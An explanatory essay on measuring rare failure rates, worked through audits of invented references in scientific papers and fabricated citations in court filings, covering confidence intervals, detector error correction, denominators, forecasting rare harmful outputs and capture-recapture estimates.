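To estimate a failure rate, someone needs a count of failures, a count of the cases in which one could have occurred, and a detector, the person or program that decides what counts as a failure. Invented references in scientific papers make a good worked case, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and public databases list most of those that do. (Lawyers file invented citations in court too, but scientific papers are easier to check in bulk.)

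In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced to a source. The researcher who ran it withdrew the figure that November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked the same 50 papers and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, which means the first estimate was more than 100 times too high.

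The first audit used software to extract citations from PDF files and look them up. It classified 939 of 5,514 (17.0%) as "phantoms". A reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter went back to the data. Software errors had produced many of the phantoms. When the PDF conversion lost the space after a DOI, a permanent identifier for a published work, the software treated the next few words as part of the identifier and failed to find it. It also seems to have counted fragments of tables and captions as citations. None of the 939 phantoms was a fabrication. İlter could later verify automatically that 652 were real works, and 208 matched no reference in the papers.

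The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones. The first audit therefore raised 939 false alarms and missed all 13 fabricated references.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' typesetting files, which avoids the PDF problem. The new software looked up each reference in several databases and recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a database that failed to respond couldn't make a real work look invented. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful references with help from an AI assistant.

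Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed real details with invented ones. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but with invented authors and a longer title, so anyone who looked up the identifier would have found a real paper. The software's list of 49 likely fabrications included only five of the 13. It missed the other eight because they resembled real works with slightly wrong titles. Reporting all 49 without reading them would have given a rate of 0.54%, almost four times too high, even though the list omitted most of the actual fabrications.

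The new figure is limited too, because no second person judged the references independently and there is therefore no kappa or other measure of agreement. Most of the verdicts are also based on the database record and general knowledge instead of a separate search.

### How precise 13 in 9,012 is

If the 9,012 references are a random sample from similar papers, another sample would probably contain a few more or fewer than 13 fabrications. The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.07% to 0.22%. This method works badly when failures are rare. If the audit had found no fabrications, the interval would have been 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the true rate was certain to be zero.

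The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed count unsurprising. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For İlter's audit, p̂ is 13/9,012, or 0.001443, so the ends are

(0.001443 + 0.000213 ± 0.000812) / 1.000426

or 0.08% and 0.25%. The interval extends further above the observed 0.14% than below it, which makes sense because the true rate can't be less than zero.

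A confidence interval accounts only for random error. The Wilson interval for the first audit's 939 phantoms in 5,514 citations is narrow, from 16.1% to 18.0%, but far from the actual rate of fabrication. Collecting more citations with the same software would have made the interval narrower but no more accurate.

The formula also assumes that the references are independent, but they weren't, because 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would have been about 0.02%, and another 50 surveys might include no papers like them, or five. Treating each paper as a cluster, like repeated answers to one maths problem, roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.04 to about 0.09 percentage points. The uncertainty range is therefore much wider than 0.08% to 0.25%.

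When a tester finds no failures at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Someone who checks 200 references and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.8/n, because it allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.)

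Someone who checked 1,000 references picked at random from İlter's corpus would have had about a 24% chance of finding no fabrications. They could then have correctly concluded that the rate was below 0.3%, but it would have been wrong to say that the papers contained no invented references. To conclude that the rate was below 0.14%, they would have needed to check about 2,100 references and find no fabrications.

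### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Several free programs now check reference lists. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 good and 33 bad. One program, RefChecker, flagged 32 of the 33 bad references but also 36 of the 71 good ones.

The share of bad cases that a detector catches is its sensitivity, which for RefChecker is 32/33, or 97%. The share of good cases that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity, which is 35/71, or 49%. The rate at which a detector raises flags depends on both:

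observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

İlter's corpus shows why the correction matters. It contained 13 fabricated references and 8,999 others. If the five programs performed as they did in the test, they would produce these results:

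| Program | Bad references caught in the test (of 33) | Good references flagged in the test (of 71) | Expected false alarms in İlter's corpus | Expected fabrications caught (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 4,560 | 13 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 4,310 | 12 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 3,550 | 11 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 6,720 | 9 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 2,530 | 7 |

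RefChecker would flag about half of İlter's corpus, and only one flag in 360 would mark a real fabrication. In the test, 32 of its 68 flags were right. The test result was better because a third of the test references were bad, compared with about one in 700 in İlter's corpus. For half its flags to be right in that corpus, RefChecker could wrongly flag no more than about one good reference in 700.

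These projections are rough. The test was small, and Badalova and Mayr counted errors such as a wrong DOI as bad references, while İlter counted only works that don't exist. The programs might also do better with clean source files, since some of their errors come from reading PDFs.

In principle, the formula can recover the true rate from RefChecker's flags. RefChecker would flag 50.8% of the references, and correcting for its specificity of 49.3% and sensitivity of 97.0% gives back the true rate of 0.14%. But if the specificity were really 50%, the same flags would imply a true rate of 1.6%. The test included only 71 good references, which is too few to distinguish 49.3% from 50%, and the Wilson interval for the specificity runs from 38% to 61%. Over that range, the corrected rate runs from below zero, an impossible value, to about 20%. The correction is useful when failures are common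 or the specificity has been measured very precisely, and neither is true here.

It is better to read the flagged items by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this in *HalluCitation Matters* for 17,842 papers from six conferences on language processing. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and they confirmed an invented reference in 295 of those. About 5% of papers with a single flag had an invented reference, compared with all papers with nine or more flags. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the database. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the published paper but garbled in the database.

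Reading the flagged references removes false alarms but doesn't show how many failures the software missed. A good way to estimate the misses is to plant some invented references in the lists and count how many the software catches, as long as the planted ones are as well disguised as the invented ones already there. Checking a random sample of unflagged references would hardly help, because the failures are so rare. If 1,000 unflagged references all proved genuine, the failure rate among them could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, twice the total rate that İlter found.

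### What the large audits counted

Two audits published in 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers. A letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues examined biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from 2020 onwards in four large collections across the sciences. It estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

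The headline results use different units:

| Audit | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, early 2026 | Papers with at least one invented reference | 1 in 277 (0.36%) |
| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 | Papers with at least one invented reference | 275 in 10,606 (2.59%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | References in biomedical papers | 0.27% |
| İlter, September 2025 to January 2026 | References in surveys of language models | 0.14% |

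The last column can't be used to rank these fields, because a rate per paper depends on how many references each paper has and on whether the invented references are concentrated in a few papers. İlter's surveys averaged about 180 references. If the invented references had been spread at random, a rate of 0.14% would have affected about 23% of the surveys, or 11 papers, according to the formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)^n. Only four surveys (8%) were affected, because most of the invented references were in two papers.

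The trend can also differ between the two units. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers affected rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, while the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose about fourteenfold, from 4.0 to 56.9. The second figure rose faster because the average number of fabrications per affected paper also increased, from about 1.1 to about 1.6.

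A journal editor planning corrections needs the share of papers with at least one invented reference, while a reader about to look up one citation needs the share of references that are invented. That average is a poor guide, though, once the reader has found another invented reference in the same list. Sakai and colleagues can't give a rate per reference because they stopped checking each paper once they had confirmed one invented reference. This saved a lot of work and was enough to count the affected papers, which was their aim.

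### Two audits of the same archive

The *Lancet* audit and Zhao's both examined PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in more than three years of papers. Zhao and colleagues used a 10% sample of the archive to estimate that there were 8,140 in August 2025 alone.

Zhao's estimate is about 27 times as high as the *Lancet* audit's when both are expressed per 10,000 papers. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

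The references that the *Lancet* audit left out probably explain part of the gap. The audit checked only those with an identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million. An invented reference may well have no identifier, or one that leads nowhere. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) described a materials science paper with at least nine invented references, all with DOIs that didn't work. That paper was also outside PubMed. For the excluded references to explain the whole gap, a little over 1% of them would have to be invented. That is plausible, but testing it would require checking a sample.

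The audits also treated doubtful cases differently. The *Lancet* audit put each suspicious reference through several filters to avoid calling real works fabricated, and reported that 91% of the references its system identified as fabricated were fabricated. If so, around 360 of the 4,046 are real works. Practical Neurology, a medical magazine, notes that the audit didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its methods to judge them properly.

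Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented without deciding which ones were. They measured the share of titles that they couldn't find in three large databases. That share had been fairly steady until late 2022, before language models came into wide use. They treated any later excess over that level as an estimate of invented references. The estimate includes well-disguised inventions that a cautious filter would drop, but it also rises with anything else that has made titles harder to find since 2022.

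The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum, after allowing for false alarms. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the total, but it is less certain and doesn't show which references are invented.

### What a baseline from before 2023 adds

Some real references will always look invented because databases have gaps and software makes mistakes. In Zhao's audit, 4.9% of titles had no match at first. Removing items such as web pages and repairing badly copied titles reduced this to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar. Of 111 million references, 1.54% is about 1.7 million, far more than the estimated number of invented references. The baseline lets the researchers subtract ordinary errors without examining each one.

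Sakai's figures give a rough test of this approach, because they include both the software's flags and the results of checking by hand:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that the software flagged | 14.30% | 18.06% | 3.76 |
| Papers with a confirmed invented reference | 0.28% | 2.59% | 2.31 |

Reporting the raw flags for 2025 would have overstated the confirmed rate sevenfold. Subtracting the 2024 flags gives 3.76 points, much closer to the confirmed increase of 2.31. The remaining gap could be extra noise in 2025 or inventions that the hand check missed because Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

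A baseline would probably have prevented the error in İlter's first audit too. Running the same software on surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would have produced thousands of broken identifiers and table fragments. Chatbots could hardly have caused a "phantom rate" that was already high that year.

The method works only if ordinary errors stay constant. If authors in 2025 cited more very recent preprints that databases hadn't yet listed, the share of missing titles would rise even if nobody had invented a reference. Zhao's search of Google Scholar reduces this risk but may not remove it.

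The rise after 2022 is so sharp that language models are very likely its main cause, but neither audit is enough to determine what share of it they caused. Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in fields whose papers show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports this explanation. Topaz and colleagues listed other possible contributors, including companies that sell fake papers and changes in which journals the archive covers.

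### Choosing the denominator

Audits of published papers also don't measure how often chatbots invent references. Experiments that test language models directly find far higher rates. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced were invented. The same study examined 2.2 million citations in published papers from eight computing conferences, and its software flagged only 0.12% as potentially problematic. These results can both be right, because most published references don't come from a chatbot and authors catch some of the bad ones.

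The estimate also depends on which papers are checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, by August 2025, 2.2% of references were invented in manuscripts that moderators at the preprint site arXiv had rejected, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. An audit of only the papers arXiv publishes therefore underestimates the rate of invented references across all submissions.

Researchers also have to decide how to count cases that the detector couldn't judge. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether the web addresses that models cite work, and reports that 8.5% of GPT-5.1's don't. But 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses were on Reddit, which limits automated checks, and Rao and colleagues counted these as working after trying some by hand. Counting them all as broken would have raised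 the rate to 26.7%. The spot checks make 8.5% much more believable, but the paper gives both figures, so readers can see how much the decision affects the result.

Scores for factual accuracy have the same problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models thousands of factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or only partly answered.

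A hallucination rate of 59% sounds as though most of a model's answers are false. But if the model answers 80% of questions correctly, the 59% applies only to the other 20%. It is wrong on 0.59 × 20%, or about 12%, of all questions. The table compares that model with another imaginary one, each answering 1,000 questions with no partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
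| Wrong | 118 | 240 |
| Declined | 82 | 360 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 11.8% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 12.9% | 37.5% |

Model B gives twice as many wrong answers but has the lower hallucination rate, because it declines to answer more often. It also answers fewer questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the company's list, at 8%.

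An advantage of the company's definition is that the hallucination rate depends less on how many easy questions the test contains. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' overall scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. Suppose it removed 500 questions that Model A had answered correctly. A's wrong answers would double as a share of all questions, from 11.8% to 23.6%, but its hallucination rate would stay at 59%. The rate is therefore a better measure of what a model does when it doesn't know, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer would learn more from the last row of the table.

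Kalai and colleagues recommend separating correct answers, errors and abstentions. Publishing a count of each would let readers calculate whichever rate they need. On one factual test, they report, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. An accuracy score alone would not show this difference.

Measuring changes in a rate also requires a stable set of questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures predate the October revision, which removed easy questions, so they are comparable with each other but not directly with later ones. Removing those questions would affect a model's rate unless the model had answered them all correctly.

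### Failures too rare to sample

A sample with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. If a tester sends a model 900 requests for dangerous instructions and the model refuses them all, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 300, with about 95% confidence. The next 90,000 similar requests could therefore produce anywhere from no failures to about 300.

Jones and colleagues get more information from the same 900 requests by estimating each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce the harmful output. A single refusal does not show whether the model was almost certain to refuse or nearly complied. One way to estimate the probability is to send the request hundreds of times and count the failures. A method that needs less computation is to choose a particular harmful sentence and use the model's probabilities for each token to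 calculate how likely the model is to write it.

The forecast uses only the ten requests with the highest probabilities, since these account for most of the risk. If p is a request's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Theory about extreme values suggests that, for the riskiest requests, a graph of this score against the logarithm of the number of requests should be close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

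Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halved when the number of requests grew tenfold. If the straight line continues, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a one in 100 chance, the riskiest of 100,000 one in ten, and the riskiest of a million about one in three.

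Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten. Across the range of test sizes, it underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

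The method requires access to the model to run it many times on the same request, which an auditor can't do for invented references in published papers. A developer can do this with a chatbot, but a forecast from ten requests depends heavily on which ten are in the test. The forecast also assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests, but people who want harmful instructions change their wording when a model refuses.

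The line is also untested at larger scales. The experiments extended it to at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained, but going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extending it to a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold, but checking would take millions or billions of requests, which they consider too expensive.

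## Reading collections of reported incidents

Court filings are harder to check in bulk than scientific papers, so most evidence about invented citations in court comes from decisions in which a judge discussed one. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, has collected these decisions since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 116 entries when Willison described it that May, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

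Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and "explicitly found (or implied)" that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side isn't normally enough, though he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgement call. He doesn't try to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

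Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of error, the outcome and any fine. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in June 2023, lists the party as a lawyer and the tool as ChatGPT, and records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation, seven misrepresented cases and a $5,000 fine.

The database's total includes many cases that did not involve lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries in mid-October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, gives the example of a law firm's manager who mistakes the total, then 2,184, for the number of sanctions against lawyers.

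### What drives the count

An invented citation has to get through several stages before it reaches the database. Someone has to draft a filing with AI, the AI has to invent a citation, and the filer has to miss it. Then the judge or the other side has to notice, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. The expected count is therefore a product:

count = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those with an invented citation × share noticed × share written up × share found

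This imaginary example shows how the count can rise while the tools improve:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 1% | 18% |
| Share of those with an invented citation | 20% | 5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those that a judge writes about | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that the collector finds | 40% | 80% |
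| Entries in the database | 40 | 720 |

In the second year, an AI-drafted filing is a quarter as likely to contain an invented citation as in the first, but the database grows 18 times as fast. The number of filings with invented citations is only 4.5 times as high. The rest of the increase comes from courts noticing twice the share of these filings and the collector finding twice the share of those the courts notice.

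Some evidence suggests that use has risen this quickly. A study of 1,600 filings by people representing themselves in US federal courts found that AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026, according to Georgetown Law's critique of the study, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. The critique objects that the study relied on detection software, which is often wrong, and ignored other reasons why people go to court without a lawyer, such as the economy.

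The number of such people has grown too. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. In a 2026 survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

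Courts have also given lawyers more reason to look for fake citations. An ABA Journal report from June 2026, excerpted by the blogger Kip Currier, describes judges who criticised lawyers for failing to spot fakes in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had kept quiet about AI errors.

The collector's methods also matter. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Lawyers who receive alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" send him examples, according to a press report that Currier quotes. At first he found three or four cases a month, but by the time the list reached 509 he often received three or four in a day.

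Two British collections show how much the total depends on who compiles it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales over most of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's list covers the whole UK and includes suspected and disputed cases. It had 76 entries on 3 September, as Lee (2026) reported in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 eight weeks later.

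### Whether the problem grew, and whether it is shrinking

An article on Social Science Space plots the monthly counts and describes 2025 as "an explosion of hallucination incidents". Part of the increase probably comes from better collection, since Charlotin started in April 2025 and had to search retrospectively for anything older. But his database contains 14 US decisions involving lawyers from 2024 and 207 from 2025. If the true number had been the same in both years, he would have missed at least 93% of the 2024 decisions. Legal databases make old decisions as easy to search as new ones, so the number of decisions almost certainly rose. The number of bad filings probably rose too, but not necessarily by the same factor.

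In 2026, by contrast, the counts fell. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. According to Robert, Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

Some of this fall may disappear as older decisions enter the database. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. If the quarters referred to when Charlotin added the entries, the database would have had about 1,630 entries on 17 May. It had 1,455, so the quarters must refer to when the courts decided the cases, and roughly 175 decisions made by 17 May were added later. The drop between the second and third quarters is only 59, so late additions could cancel it.

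A real fall in decisions could also have causes other than better models. Filers may be checking more carefully, particularly where they have to. In May 2026, for example, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Judges who have seen dozens of fake citations may also strike them out without writing a decision, which would lower the count even if the filings were no better.

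### Error rates of the tools

Researchers have also tested the tools directly. In an early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and co-authors asked models questions such as what a given case had decided. A later team checked 300 of the answers by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct, though those 300 may not be typical of all the answers in the study.

Companies then sold legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues tested several in *Hallucination Free?* (2025). LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave misleading or false information for more than one query in six, and Westlaw's tool did so for a third of queries.

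The team that checked the 300 answers later gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). They looked up the roughly 8,000 resulting citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, and the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, hallucinated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

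These percentages are per citation, but a single invented citation can get a filing into the database. Newer models also cite more cases in each document. Suppose that GPT-3.5 cites five cases and the newer models cite 20, and that each citation is independent of the others. The formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, then gives these results:

| Model | Citations per document (assumed) | Invented citations | Documents with at least one |
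|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 25% | 76% |
| Best GPT-4o | 20 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 | 6.57% | 74% |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.1 is almost four times as accurate as GPT-3.5 per citation but produces a bad document about as often. In practice, fake citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower all three figures in the last column. GPT-3.5 also cited mostly famous cases, while later models cite more obscure ones, which are harder to check.

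Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem of invented citations won't correct itself as models improve. Their test is good evidence that progress wasn't steady up to late 2025, but it covers one company's models and none from 2026. They based the test's 92 requests on filings in which courts had found invented citations, so models may invent them less often in ordinary legal work. Their graph of affected court cases shows a running total, which can't fall even if new cases become rare.

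Neither the database nor the tests give the share of filings affected. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets about 0.002%. This figure includes only documented problems, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, as LexBlog acknowledges. Most of the 40 million cases may also never have involved an AI-drafted document.

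An estimate based on the tools is more than a thousand times LexBlog's figure, though the two count different things. If people without lawyers used AI to draft 18% of their filings, and 22% of those drafts had an invented citation, about 4% of all their filings would be affected, assuming nobody checks anything before filing. The missing information is how many people use AI for filings and how many invented citations they catch.

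### Who appears in the database

Lee published a breakdown of his UK list when it reached 100 entries. Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%. People representing themselves accounted for 64% and lawyers or their firms for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the figures "do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct among different groups". To compare courts, he would need to know how many decisions each one publishes and how many of the people appearing there have no lawyer.

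Lee also warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly, and that the total is a count of research entries, which aren't necessarily separate judgments. He still considers the problem significant. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three UK cases, and he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used Charlotin's data in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to examine 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025, and looked up the size of each law firm involved. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

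Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small or solo practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. This describes the cases in the sample, but it doesn't show that small firms make the mistake more often. She herself describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". The size of any difference depends on how much of the work they do:

| Share of all briefs filed by firms of up to 25 lawyers (assumed) | Their share of the cases | Their rate compared with larger firms |
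|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 6 times as high |
| 80% | 90% | 2.25 times as high |
| 90% | 90% | The same |

In the first row, small firms have 90/60 = 1.5 times their share of the cases and larger firms have 10/40 = 0.25 times theirs, a ratio of 1.5/0.25 = 6. Counting firms or lawyers would be a poor substitute for counting briefs, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers counts as one firm, and many of its lawyers may never go to court.

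The finding about ChatGPT is even weaker. The tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and in 18 of those it was ChatGPT. Without knowing how many lawyers use each tool, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT is worse than the others or just more widely used.

### Whether AI was responsible

Invented citations existed before chatbots. Liu and colleagues mention one from a federal court in Puerto Rico in 2009, and their checking software found more than ten citation errors in briefs filed before 2022. A typing error can also turn a real reference into one that leads to the wrong case. Invented citations were rare before chatbots, so AI is the most likely explanation for one today, but a collector who assumes AI was responsible will sometimes be wrong.

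Charlotin's database records some of this doubt. In a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the court wrote that a man without a lawyer may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin lists the tool as "Implied". Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, Vaquill counted 321 that list the tool as "Implied", 145 that list it as "Unidentified" and 117 that name it. More than half of these entries depend at least partly on someone's reading of what a court implied.

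A case from December 2026 shows how an uncertain entry can come to be treated as certain. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and referred her for possible discipline without deciding where they came from, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

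Axis Intelligence, which runs a tracker of AI incidents, listed the case with generative AI as the system involved, although its own rules exclude judgments that don't establish the origin of a false citation. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, and only the classification was wrong. Newsroom America couldn't determine whether a person or an automated check had made the mistake.

The lawyer's denial doesn't settle the matter either. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case also before the Nebraska Supreme Court, the wife's side said that AI had produced the many false citations in the husband's brief, according to the judgment. When a justice asked the husband's lawyer if he had used AI, he said no. He admitted days later that he had, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*.

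A good list would label court findings, admissions, allegations and denials separately, and keep the labels up to date. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* does part of this. It includes three cases, *Prososki* among them, in which the court didn't decide whether AI was responsible. The tracker identifies these cases, so readers can count with or without them.

Proving AI use from the text alone is even harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers ran a detector on a set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, and it flagged from 10% to 98% of them, depending on the settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so a detector has fewer distinguishing features to use.

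The researchers calibrated detectors with filings that AI had definitely helped to write, taken from Charlotin's database. They then estimated how many new filings were more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI-assisted drafting was almost absent in 2022, but by 2026 over a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined showed signs of it.

Stanford HAI treats the database cases as ones where "we *know* AI must have been used". That is too strong for entries like the one from Western Australia. A few wrong entries would barely affect a calibration based on many filings, though they could seriously harm the lawyers named. A bigger worry is that people who file invented citations are careless. Someone who edits an AI draft thoroughly may produce text that resembles neither group, so the method could miss it.

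### Estimating what two lists both missed

Two incomplete lists can help estimate how many decisions are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that list A has n₁ decisions, list B has n₂, and m are on both. List B has then found m/n₁ of the decisions on list A. If the lists are independent, B should have found the same fraction of all N decisions, so n₂/N = m/n₁, and

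N = n₁ × n₂ / m

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives real list sizes. On 5 June 2026 the legal research service Lexis had attached a warning about suspect citations to 889 US decisions, and its rival Westlaw had done so to 797. The overlap isn't known, but it would make a large difference:

| Decisions on both lists (assumed) | On at least one list | Estimated total | Missing from both |
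|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 986 | 1,012 | 26 |
| 600 | 1,086 | 1,181 | 95 |
| 500 | 1,186 | 1,417 | 231 |

Charlotin had 1,058 US cases at about the same time, which is more than the estimate in the top row. An overlap of 700 would therefore mean that he used a broader definition or that the Lexis and Westlaw lists weren't independent.

The two lists probably aren't independent, because both are more likely to include a decision that discusses fake citations for ten pages than one that mentions them in a footnote. If there are 1,000 decisions of each kind, and each list finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, both lists have 900 entries, with 640 + 10 = 650 in common. The formula then gives 900 × 900 / 650, or about 1,246, when the true total is 2,000.

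Estimating the two kinds separately solves the problem in this example. The obvious decisions give 800 × 800 / 640 = 1,000, and the obscure ones give 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000. In practice, a collector could separate federal from state decisions, or long discussions from short ones, but some dependence would remain.

Lists that share sources are the worst ones to compare when looking for missed incidents. Charlotin's helpers use Lexis alerts, so his list depends partly on what Lexis contains. Liu and colleagues merged their own list with his, so comparing the merged list with his would reveal nothing about what he missed.

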